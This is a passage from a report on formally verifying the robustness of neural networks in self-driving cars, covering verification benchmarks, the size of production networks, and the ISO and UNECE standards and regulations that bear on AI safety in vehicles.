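Verifiers can also check whether a network still gives the right answer when the camera moves slightly. The contest's MetaRoom benchmark tests this for networks that recognise objects indoors, and α,β-CROWN proved 93 of its 100 properties. However, the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 30 mph covers in less than a millionth of a second.

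Production systems are far larger than any of these networks. The reduced YOLO network takes 8,112 input values, while a one-megapixel colour image has 3 million, and a car may have several cameras. Manufacturers rarely publish the size of their networks, but even EM-VLM4AD, the smallest model in the tests by Hua and colleagues, has more than 400 times as many parameters as the largest traffic-sign classifier in the contest. Developers who want to find failures in networks of that size have to rely on attacks.

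### Vehicle standards and system safety

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is the main international document on AI safety in cars. Manufacturers who follow it start with the hazards a vehicle could cause, derive safety requirements for its AI components from them, and present evidence that the components meet those requirements. It builds on ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but a function isn't good enough for the situation. Yan and Yin connect adversarial examples with the latter. Deliberate attacks on a vehicle also fall under the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434.

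ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks in any industry, including how to state a property and choose a method for checking it. The user chooses the property and the perturbation radius, so a manufacturer could follow the standard and still prove something of little relevance to driving.

These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The rules of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) are binding in the many countries that apply them. UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life and to test their protective measures before approval. Regulation 157 sets requirements for automated lane keeping on motorways. UNECE also drafted a broader regulation on automated driving for adoption in 2026. It relies on a safety case (a structured argument with evidence),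 audits, track and road tests, and monitoring after sale. The robustness article of the EU AI Act does not apply directly to cars, which have their own approval law.

None of these rules sets a radius or a minimum accuracy under attack. A robustness result can still support a safety case, but only as evidence for a narrow claim. A proof that a classifier keeps recognising a stop sign when every pixel changes by up to 2/255 does not cover a sticker, low sun or a branch in front of the sign. The manufacturer would need other evidence for those conditions, and would also have to show that the car stops once the network recognises the sign.

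Tests of the whole car cannot replace tests of the network. A car that gets stop sign locations from a map could pass every road test with a weak sign detector, then fail to stop at a new sign that isn't on the map yet.
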